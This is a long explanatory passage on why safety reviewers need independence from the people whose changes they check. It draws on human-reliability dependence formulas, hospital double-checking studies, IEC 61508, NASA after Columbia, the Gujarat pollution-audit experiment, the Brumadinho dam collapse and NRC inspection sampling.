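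Researchers have not measured the average effect of safety paperwork on major accidents, and may never do so. The evidence that paperwork often differs from what people actually do is much better, because it comes from refinery inspections, accident inquiries, a construction site and an operating theatre. Researchers got most of it by comparing the record with the work, which they could do without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

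## Why a reviewer from the change owner's group adds little

A company can have a second person compare each change record with the work before approving it. A colleague of the change owner is likely to miss the same things the owner missed, but is the easiest person to ask because they are nearby and know the equipment. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. When it is high, a second signature adds much less than people expect.

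### Where dependence comes from

In the invented valve case, the engineer relies on an old figure of 8,500 kilograms an hour, from before the plant fitted a larger heater. A colleague on her maintenance team who reviews the calculation may share her assumption that the design figures on file are still correct. People on all sides of the Nimrod work shared a similar belief, that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

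Even a more sceptical reviewer may have only the information the change owner gave him. The reviewers of the Boeing 787 battery, for example, all relied on its maker's conclusions. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) warns that a checker who hears the first person's answer tends to look for confirmation of it and catches fewer errors.

The reviewer and the change owner may also share incentives. If their team has promised a restart by Friday and the reviewer finds a problem, he will have to work the weekend too.

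Finally, the owner may have authority over the reviewer. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes work on checking at a British nuclear operator, where staff might not raise concerns about the work of someone who outranked them. Boeing's delegated staff were in a similar position.

Each way a reviewer depends on the change owner needs its own remedy. A consultant from another city has no reason to fear the maintenance manager, but will still approve the same valve if the manager sends only the old file.

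### The handbook's formulas

Nuclear engineers have had formulas for dependence for more than 40 years. They come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, a Sandia National Laboratories report that analysts use to estimate how often people in a plant will make mistakes. The formulas give the chance that a second checker misses an error that the first person has already missed, where *p* is the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working independently. The last two columns assume that each person alone would miss 10% of errors.

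| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | If *p* = 0.1 | Both miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five THERP dependency equations have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this formula is that the second checker goes along with the first person a fraction *a* of the time and checks properly otherwise.

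On this model, a more skilled colleague doesn't help much. If dependence is high and the company replaces the second checker with someone who would miss only 1% of errors alone, the share that both people miss falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. If the company instead keeps the second checker's skill the same and reduces dependence from high to low, the share falls from 5.5% to 1.45%.

More signatures from the same group help less than the formulas predict. For three reviewers after the engineer, each highly dependent on the one before, the model gives a joint miss rate of about 1.7%. But the model assumes that each person is influenced only by the one immediately before, which the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook says is not entirely valid. If all three reviewers use the out-of-date heater figure, all three will pass the valve, and the true joint miss rate for that kind of error is the engineer's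 10%.

Two reviewers who have never met can also make the same mistakes, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Suppose one flaw in eight is so obscure that each reviewer misses it 80% of the time, and each always catches the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all flaws, and both miss 8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar effect in computer programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. An outside reviewer can avoid the owner's habits and pressures, but may still find the same flaws hard to see.

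### Where the levels come from

The handbook's levels are expert judgements, not measurements. The 1980 draft says that the best way to assess dependence is to calculate it from real data, and offers the model for use when there is none. It gives no set rules for choosing among low, moderate and high dependence, but advises analysts to assume more when two people are similar in status, training and responsibility, or when their tasks are close together in time and place. It also advises taking the higher level when in doubt. This advice points towards high dependence for two engineers on the same team. The draft calls it "most unusual" for one person's check of another's work to be fully independent. It also allows for negative dependence, where rivalry makes someone check a colleague's work harder, but leaves it out of the model as relatively rare in nuclear plants.

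Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, give an example of how an analyst chooses a level of dependence between operators. After a small leak of reactor coolant, the most junior of three operators leaves the control room to change some valves. One of the two who remain works at the control panels, and the other directs the junior operator by telephone. The handbook's table suggested low to moderate dependence between a shift supervisor and the other operators, but Bell and Swain chose high dependence for the pair in the control room because the one on the telephone would mostly trust the other to get things right. They judged that he would still catch about half of the other's errors. Their judgment is sensible, but "about half" is a guess about people in an imagined emergency, and another analyst could justify a different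 number.

Yang and Park say that the original values had no documented technical basis and that the field still relies on them. They have started to estimate the values from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's "moderate" value of 14.3%. These results don't yet justify raising the handbook's values, because each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the list includes only pairs with a joint failure, which tends to make dependence look high. The same student also performed both actions in a pair, whereas a review involves two people. In 2021 the NRC published a model in which the analyst considers how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This should make the analyst's reasoning easier to follow, but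 the analyst still has to judge the size of the effect.

The formulas are therefore good for showing why dependence matters and poor for predicting how many errors a particular reviewer will catch.

### When nurses check each other

The closest thing to a test comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Studies have compared double-checking with single-checking, but the benefit of the second check remains uncertain.

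*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, though the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that would have reached patients after a single check. A second checker who would miss 10% of errors when working alone would miss only 55% even at the handbook's "high" level of dependence. The nurses may have been even more dependent than that, or some of them may have skipped the second check, but the error rates can't show which.

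*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a similar effect, with double-checking associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that a hospital in Victoria found no significant difference in administration errors when it let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. But staff reported only four errors in the seven months of single-checking and five in the same months of the previous year, too few to show much about the effect of the change.

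A survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, *Medical error in neonatal units*, shows how hard it is to judge double-checking from hospitals' policies alone. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Yet units that double-checked nothing did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to cause more errors than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing their staff were to report mistakes.

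The results are weak partly because double checks are rarely independent in practice. Human Reliability reports a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with the double-checking policy more than 90% of the time but checked independently in 1% of cases. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists barriers such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

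The study of missed doses cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons in the review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. They mainly tested dependent checks, which seem to add little. That fits the theory, but we don't know whether independent checks would do much better, because hardly anyone has tried them on a large scale.

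Watson and Sides found that companies in high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite having little evidence that they work. They also mention cases where one person does better than two. At the nuclear operator they studied, checks had become habitual, and some staff relied on someone else to spot their errors.

### Independence in the engineering standards

Some engineering standards specify how independent a reviewer must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as a trip that shuts off a heater when the pressure gets too high. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge whether the system will reduce the risk as much as required.

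The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes a functional safety assessment from an audit and from validation. An audit establishes whether people followed suitable procedures. Validation establishes whether the finished system meets its specified requirements. Assessors also consider whether those requirements were right. For example, a trip designed for the old heater could pass both an audit and validation, and the assessor would be the one expected to ask about the new heater. The assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

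The standard defines three degrees of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work, and an independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table of the minimum independence required at each safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and a SIL 4 system less than one in 10,000. A second table sets the minimum by the worst likely consequence instead. In the first edition, IEC (1998), that table covers the stages before and after the system is built, including later modifications. Both tables have the same four steps.

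| By integrity level | By consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Organisation |

Where there are two options for the reviewer, the one more separate from the owner's group suits a design that is new, complex or unlike anything the company has built before. But an owner who decides whether a design is new can get that wrong in the same way as a screening answer, as Boeing's engineers did when they decided that MCAS was not new.

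A large company can use its own staff to meet even the strictest requirement, for an "independent organisation". Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* quotes a note in the standard that allows this if the staff are skilled and are separate from the main developers in management and resources. In a small company where everyone reports to the same manager, even an "independent person" may have to come from outside.

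These rules do more to free an assessor from the owner's authority than from reliance on the owner's information. An assessor from another organisation may still work from the owner's documents, and the 61508 Association says that assessments almost always rely on evidence from audits. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a trainer in the field, says that the way independence rises with the integrity level is widely misunderstood. Companies in the process industries, such as those running chemical plants, can also choose to follow a related standard, IEC 61511, which according to ABB is less rigid about separation between departments and organisations and doesn't tie independence to the consequences or the integrity level.

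### NASA's technical authority

NASA had plenty of safety staff when the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After film of the launch showed foam hitting the wing, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. The manager who chaired the flight's management team was also due to help manage the next launch, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

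The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report criticised the safety staff for saying little during the flight. It also found that the shuttle programme funded them, so the managers they were meant to question controlled their budget. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

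NASA set up such an authority and later divided the role among engineering, safety and health specialists, who are paid from outside the programmes they review. A programme manager who disagrees can't overrule them. The dispute goes up a separate chain of command, if necessary to the head of the agency.

One such dispute arose in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another area of foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch in July. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show who was right, because even risky flights usually succeed. The reviewers' independence meant that their objection reached the person accepting the risk, although he could overrule it. The engineers' requests in 2003 had stopped with the programme's own managers.

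The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because the earlier record was two losses in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit. The reform dealt mainly with incentives and authority. The reviewers were NASA engineers who had trained and worked alongside the people they reviewed, so they probably still shared many of their assumptions.

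### The case for insiders

Insiders know the system. Watson and Sides point out that a colleague familiar with a job may notice hazards that the person doing it has missed. A colleague on the maintenance team, for example, might remember when the larger heater arrived. Insiders are also available when a question comes up, while an outsider may arrive after the design is finished and changes have become expensive.

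Outside reviewers can be misled or fail to do the review properly. QinetiQ's staff signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports. A reviewer who doesn't know a plant may accept a poor explanation that an experienced operator would reject. An outside firm hoping for the owner's next contract may be as reluctant to object as a junior colleague.

The handbook's formulas give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the engineer misses 10% of errors, and an insider who would also miss 10% alone is highly dependent on her. Then 5.5% of errors get past both. An outsider who doesn't know the plant might miss 30% alone, but with low dependence on the engineer, only about 3.4% get past both of them. If both reviewers check the work, and the outsider has low dependence on the insider, about 1.8% get past all three.

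These numbers are illustrative, but they show why organizations usually keep the insiders' review and add a separate one. The insiders catch ordinary mistakes early, and the outsider looks for what the whole group has taken for granted. The gain shrinks if people take less care because they expect someone else to check. If the engineer becomes careless and misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, the three together miss about 3.7%, which is more than the engineer and the outsider alone missed when she was careful.

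The outsider's review needs to be separate in practice as well as on the organisation chart. A reviewer who asks the plant's operators how much vapour the valve must pass may learn about the heater, but one who is sent the calculation and asked to confirm that 8,500 is correct probably won't.

The second reviewer also needs a separate reporting line. If the reviewer tells the maintenance manager that the valve is too small, but the manager can close the comment and restart the plant, the change owner's group has still made the decision alone. The objection should go to someone who can stop the restart and isn't judged by whether it happens on schedule. A small company may have no such person, since the chief executive usually wants the plant running too.

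## What changes when the reviewed company no longer picks and pays the reviewer

A reviewer with a separate manager and budget, as at NASA after the Columbia accident, no longer depends on the change owner but still works for the company. An outside firm can also depend on the company, even if it is fully independent of the project team, because the company normally picks the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

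### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this kind of dependence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the board. The system was strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. The board could close a plant that submitted no audit.

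In practice, the board thought the audits were too unreliable to use and barely looked at them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors presumably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. This kind of unannounced second check on a sample of a reviewer's findings is called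 a back-check. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system to see how honest the ordinary audits were. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 41% within the limit and 19% in the band. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously good.

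Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the back-checks found that 56% were. The new system cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. This is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing a reviewer, because the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

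Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a fall of 28% for air and water pollutants combined. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

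The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

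### Which part did the work

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fixed fee, the back-checks or the bonus.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also seem to have reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants.

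The parts of the package probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could win work by being known as lenient. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee couldn't afford to run the tests. A company that copies only the cheapest part has no reason to expect the same result.

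The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations and had helped to pay for this one. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and the plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed fee. This seems acceptable because the payment doesn't depend on the result, and a plant that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has little to offer for a good report, short of a bribe. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors.

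### From pollution readings to rare accidents

The Gujarat auditors either knew how much a plant polluted or could easily have found out. The reform gave them the money to take the readings and a reason to report them truthfully. The engineer in the invented valve case was honest and wrong. Taking the choice of reviewer away from the company is a remedy for leniency, and it does much less about ignorance. (A fee that covers a proper visit might help with both.)

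Back-checks also need a second reading to compare with the first. A college can sample the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether a dam will collapse. A back-checker would have to redo the safety analysis, and might rely on the same out-of-date figure. A bonus for matching the second reviewer could then reward people for thinking alike. Back-checks should work better on the facts that support the judgement, such as the size of the heater or whether the supports in a drawing exist.

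Pollution auditors also have many more chances to be caught than dam certifiers. If an auditor invents ten readings and colleges independently check each with a 20% chance, there is an 89% chance that they check at least one. A certifier who wrongly passes one dam has only a 20% chance of a back-check. Accidents also do little to expose lenient certifiers. If a certifier has passed 20 unsafe dams, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is an 82% chance that none fails that year and the certifier's record looks as good as a strict competitor's.

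### Factory audits and random inspections

Private auditors also inspect working conditions in factories that supply large brands. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory a few weeks earlier under a standard that forbids both.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before, and when its members had less experience or training.

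A lower count may still be accurate. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed the problems from its last audit. Short and colleagues had no back-checks to show what an auditor had missed, so their evidence on payment is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But their data come from dozens of countries, and the effect they found is in the same direction. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review other research and add that auditors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services.

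Government inspectors avoid these problems because the company neither picks nor pays them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives.

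This is strong evidence that outside inspection can make work safer and not only improve the records. It doesn't show that independence was the reason, because the comparison was with no inspection, and a state inspector can also order changes and propose fines. Unlike major accidents, injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 9% difference.

### Brumadinho, 2019

At 12:28 on 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste (tailings) collapsed at the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. About 12 million cubic metres of waste poured over the mine's buildings and the communities below, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026). The collapse killed 272 people, counting two unborn babies. Brito and Boadle report in *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds* that the dead included 250 employees of Vale, the company that owned the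 mine.

Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that a mine owner must send the national mining agency such a declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year, and that a dam without one must stop operating. TÜV SÜD was independent of the people who ran the dam, but it had contracts with Vale that it could lose.

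Relatives of the dead, who are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich, cite internal documents from May 2018. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), employees warned in these documents that the firm could lose its contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam. State prosecutors in Brazil say that e-mails from the same month suggest employees knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, an advocacy group's account, alleges that the dam fell short of the required stability factor (its strength relative to the forces on it), and that employees then switched to a faulty calculation method that let it pass.

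TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that qualified engineers in Brazil followed the law and the technical standards, and that the German parent took no part. It also points out that Brazilian authorities inspected the dam in November 2018 and raised no safety concerns, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the collapse.

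If the prosecutors are right, Brumadinho resembles Gujarat's old system, with much worse consequences. They also say other certifiers had identified risks at the dam. An owner who can change certifiers after a warning has the same advantage as one who can resubmit a change until somebody approves it. Random assignment would have removed that advantage, and an assigned certifier would have had less to lose by refusing to certify the dam.

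If TÜV SÜD is right, choosing the certifier differently might not have mattered, because another honest firm could have applied the same standards and reached the same answer. The November inspection gives this some support, since Vale presumably didn't choose or pay those officials, and they apparently saw nothing alarming either. But a routine visit is a poor way to check a stability calculation, just as it was a poor way to find the hidden corrosion at Diablo Canyon.

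The courts have not yet decided which account is true. In the Munich case, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million. The court heard experts in May 2026 and began questioning TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December, but it isn't expected to rule before 2027. Munich's public prosecutors expected to finish their separate investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

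In Brazil, prosecutors charged 16 people and two companies in February 2020, and a dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until December 2022. Hearings began in February 2026 and should continue until May 2027, according to *Factsheet Brumadinho* (2026) by ECCHR, a European human rights organisation. The judge may then send the case to a jury. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the possible defendants at the start of 2026 were 11 former Vale staff and four TÜV SÜD employees. On 7 April, a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, which another court had dismissed.

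### New rules, with the owner still choosing

The mining industry's main response was the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in 2020. It requires mine owners to have independent experts review their dams, and it bars a firm from carrying out two consecutive periodic safety reviews of the same dam. Vale says it has applied the standard to all its sites, according to BTW Media.

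Short and colleagues' findings on returning auditors support changing reviewers. But the mine owner still appoints the reviewer, and each new reviewer knows the owner will make the next appointment too. Gujarat's old system also had a three-year limit, and auditors still invented readings.

In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its rules on preventing chemical accidents. One of the new rules required plants that had already had an accident to hire a third party to audit them. On 24 February 2026, under a new administration, the agency proposed changing the 2024 rules, including the audit requirement, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, still describes the changes as a proposal.

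The EPA argues that it is removing burdensome requirements where there may be no data showing that they reduce accidental releases. Probably nobody has such data on third-party audits. But major accidents are so rare that the same test would rule out most safety requirements, including the ones the agency wants to keep. A better objection to the 2024 rule is that it still let plants hire and pay their auditors, and changing that is what made the difference in Gujarat. An outside auditor may notice problems that plant staff miss, but still has a reason to be lenient if the plant does the hiring and paying. The evidence supports changing that arrangement more than it supports scrapping outside audits.

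### Cost, scarce experts and blame

Taking the choice of reviewer away from the company costs money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaning up, and produced benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though they say both figures rest on strong assumptions. For a change to a chemical plant, the fee may matter less than the delay, since an idle plant can lose more in a day than a reviewer charges for a month. A regulator could reduce this cost by assigning outside reviewers only to changes that could cause a major accident, but someone would then have to identify those changes.

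The legal scholar McAllister, in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, proposes that governments rely more on private auditors because agencies lack the resources to check everything. But according to Lawfare, she also insists that the government should select, approve and actively oversee the auditors. An agency without enough staff to inspect plants may not have enough to do this either.

Random assignment also needs a pool of people who can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers could use. But only five engineers may understand a particular kind of dam, and three of them may have worked for its owner. A random draw from a wider pool could pick someone who has no conflict of interest but doesn't know enough to reject a bad explanation. It might be better to let the regulator pick from a short list of qualified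 people, and to let the company object to a reviewer's skills without choosing the replacement.

A reviewer also needs time to learn how a complicated plant works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where that takes a lot of effort, but Short and colleagues found that auditors who return to a site report fewer problems. One non-renewable term of several years would be a reasonable compromise. The reviewer could learn the plant and wouldn't need to please anyone to keep the work, though they might still grow fond of the people there.

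An outside reviewer can also make it harder to say who is responsible. The company can point to the certificate, the certifier can say it relied on the company's data, and the regulator can say it relied on the certifier. Eckstein and Shapira argue that the outside firms companies rely on for compliance are rarely held accountable when compliance fails. Brumadinho fits that description so far. Nearly eight years after the collapse, the court in Munich is still deciding whether TÜV SÜD is liable.

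The risk is smaller if the reviewer can stop a change but can't take over responsibility for it. A mine owner would then need the certifier's approval but would remain liable if the dam failed, so the owner would still have a reason to check the calculation, including the parts the reviewer never asked to see.

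## How an independent reviewer tests a set of change records

Even when someone else chooses the reviewer, the change owner may still control which files the reviewer sees. The reviewer therefore starts by asking for the full list of changes, including the ones that staff screened out. A reviewer who sees only the fully assessed changes can't find one that wrongly skipped assessment.

### Finding every change

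US nuclear inspectors can ask for lists of changes and their safety screenings. NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) suggests requesting a list of every screening and evaluation from the last four years under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines which changes need the agency's permission. It also suggests requesting lists of revised calculations, temporary modifications and changes to maintenance schedules. An inspector can then compare the lists, since a revised calculation with no matching screening may point to a change that nobody screened.

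Purchase orders, repair orders and software release logs are also useful because people keep them whether or not they think they are making a change. If the engineer in the invented valve case had treated the new valve as a replacement in kind, the purchasing log would still show a new model number. The reviewer picks some purchases or repairs and looks for the change record that should go with each. NRC (2020), a procedure for permanently shut-down reactors, has inspectors sample maintenance as well as design changes. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the change, since Laughland found that paper records often get lost between offices.

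The reviewer also needs the reasons for each screening decision. According to the US Department of Energy's *Unreviewed Safety Question Process* (2022), assessors at the department's nuclear sites check whether the site's procedure requires staff to justify and document everything they screen out. 10 CFR 50.59 does not require this at power reactors, so a reviewer there may find a "no" without an explanation.

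### Choosing which records to read

Few reviewers have time to read every change record, so they review a sample. The NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016) sets out Inspection Procedure 71111.17T, under which inspectors visited each plant every three years and reviewed 18 to 37 of its decisions under 10 CFR 50.59. Where possible, the sample was to include 6 to 12 full evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that had not received a full evaluation. The NRC expected each inspection to take 86 to 106 hours.

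Inspectors chose changes by their safety significance, risk and complexity, and asked the NRC staff stationed at the plant for suggestions. A change's title may not show how complicated the change is, so they requested some files in advance and read them before choosing a final sample.

At the average rates for American plants, a single reactor produces about 15 evaluations and 1,425 screenings in three years, so the inspectors would read roughly half of the evaluations but less than 2% of the screenings. This is a sensible use of their time if the owner screens well, but otherwise the most dangerous changes may be among the screenings that nobody outside the plant reads.

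### What a sample of 30 can show

Suppose a plant screened out 600 changes, and 30 of them should have had a full assessment. If the reviewer picks 30 records at random, there is about a 79% chance that at least one was wrongly screened out. If only 6 of the 600 were wrongly screened out, the chance falls to about 27%, and the reviewer would have to read about 140 records to raise it to 80%.

The reviewer also has to recognise a wrong record when they see one. If they recognise only half of the wrong ones, the 79% falls to about 53%, so they would report no problems nearly half the time even though one record in 20 is wrong.

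Weighting the sample by hazard can greatly improve the chance of finding a wrong record. Suppose that 100 of the 600 changes affect the most hazardous equipment, and that four of the six wrong records are among them. A reviewer who reads 24 of those 100 and 6 of the other 500 has about a 68% chance of drawing a wrong record, compared with 27% for a random sample of 30. But if all six are among the 500 changes that looked harmless, the chance is only about 7%. The reviewer should therefore still pick a fair number of records at random, especially if the owner sorted the changes by hazard.

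The number of records a reviewer samples usually matters more than the percentage. EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, guidance from a group of contractors that run Department of Energy sites, suggests that a smaller percentage may be enough at a facility with 200 reviews a year than at one with only a few.

### Checking one record against the plant

For each record in the sample, the reviewer first redoes the screening without seeing the owner's answer. Someone else must remove the answer from the file but leave the description, drawings and specifications. The NRC's procedures don't require this, but they include a similar precaution. When inspectors want to watch operators perform an emergency action, the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) tells them to try to keep the choice of action confidential so that the test is fair.

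If the reviewer's answer differs from the owner's, the owner may still be right, because the owner knows the plant better. The reviewer should ask for the owner's reason and check it. Even a correct screening answer doesn't establish that the change is safe.

The reviewer then traces each important claim to its evidence. In the valve case, the reviewer follows the relief figure to the old calculation behind it, and then to the heater itself. A reviewer who stops at the calculation will approve a valve that they would not have approved after reading the plate on the heater. When NRC inspectors check how a plant responded to problems reported elsewhere, they are supposed to look for objective evidence beyond the owner's written evaluation. If the owner says it changed a procedure, for example, they read the procedure.

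The reviewer next inspects the equipment. The NRC checklist for these inspections includes checking whether the installed parts match the diagram and whether the supports are properly in place. Either check would have been useful at Flixborough. With software, the reviewer compares the running system's settings with those the approver saw. If inspectors can't reach an area, they may use the owner's records instead, which means they are again checking records rather than equipment.

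Finally, the reviewer checks what happened to the actions. Laughland's audits recommended giving each action a target date, reassigning it when the person responsible changes jobs, and regularly reviewing open records so that temporary changes don't outlast their limits. The reviewer should also sample closed actions, because people stop looking at an action once it's marked complete.

### What happened when inspectors had less time

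Between 2013 and 2016, inspectors using procedure 71111.17T made 88 findings in 2,915 samples, or about three per 100, according to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019). The agency then cut the visit from two weeks to one. In 2017 inspectors made six findings in 461 samples, or 1.3 per 100, and spent 4.4 hours on each sample, down from 5.8.

Regional staff blamed the shorter visits, saying it was difficult to inspect effectively in a week. They are probably at least partly right, but the NRC had also moved permanent plant modifications to a different inspection, so the 2017 teams had fewer kinds of problems to find. No finding in the five years rose above the agency's lower categories of significance.

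The figures also varied widely between regions. In 2013 inspectors in Region III made 5.8 findings per 100 samples, while those in Region I made 0.3. The plants in Region I may have been much better, or the inspectors there may have been more lenient. The agency could find out through a kind of back-check, in which inspectors from one region repeat some of the other's work.

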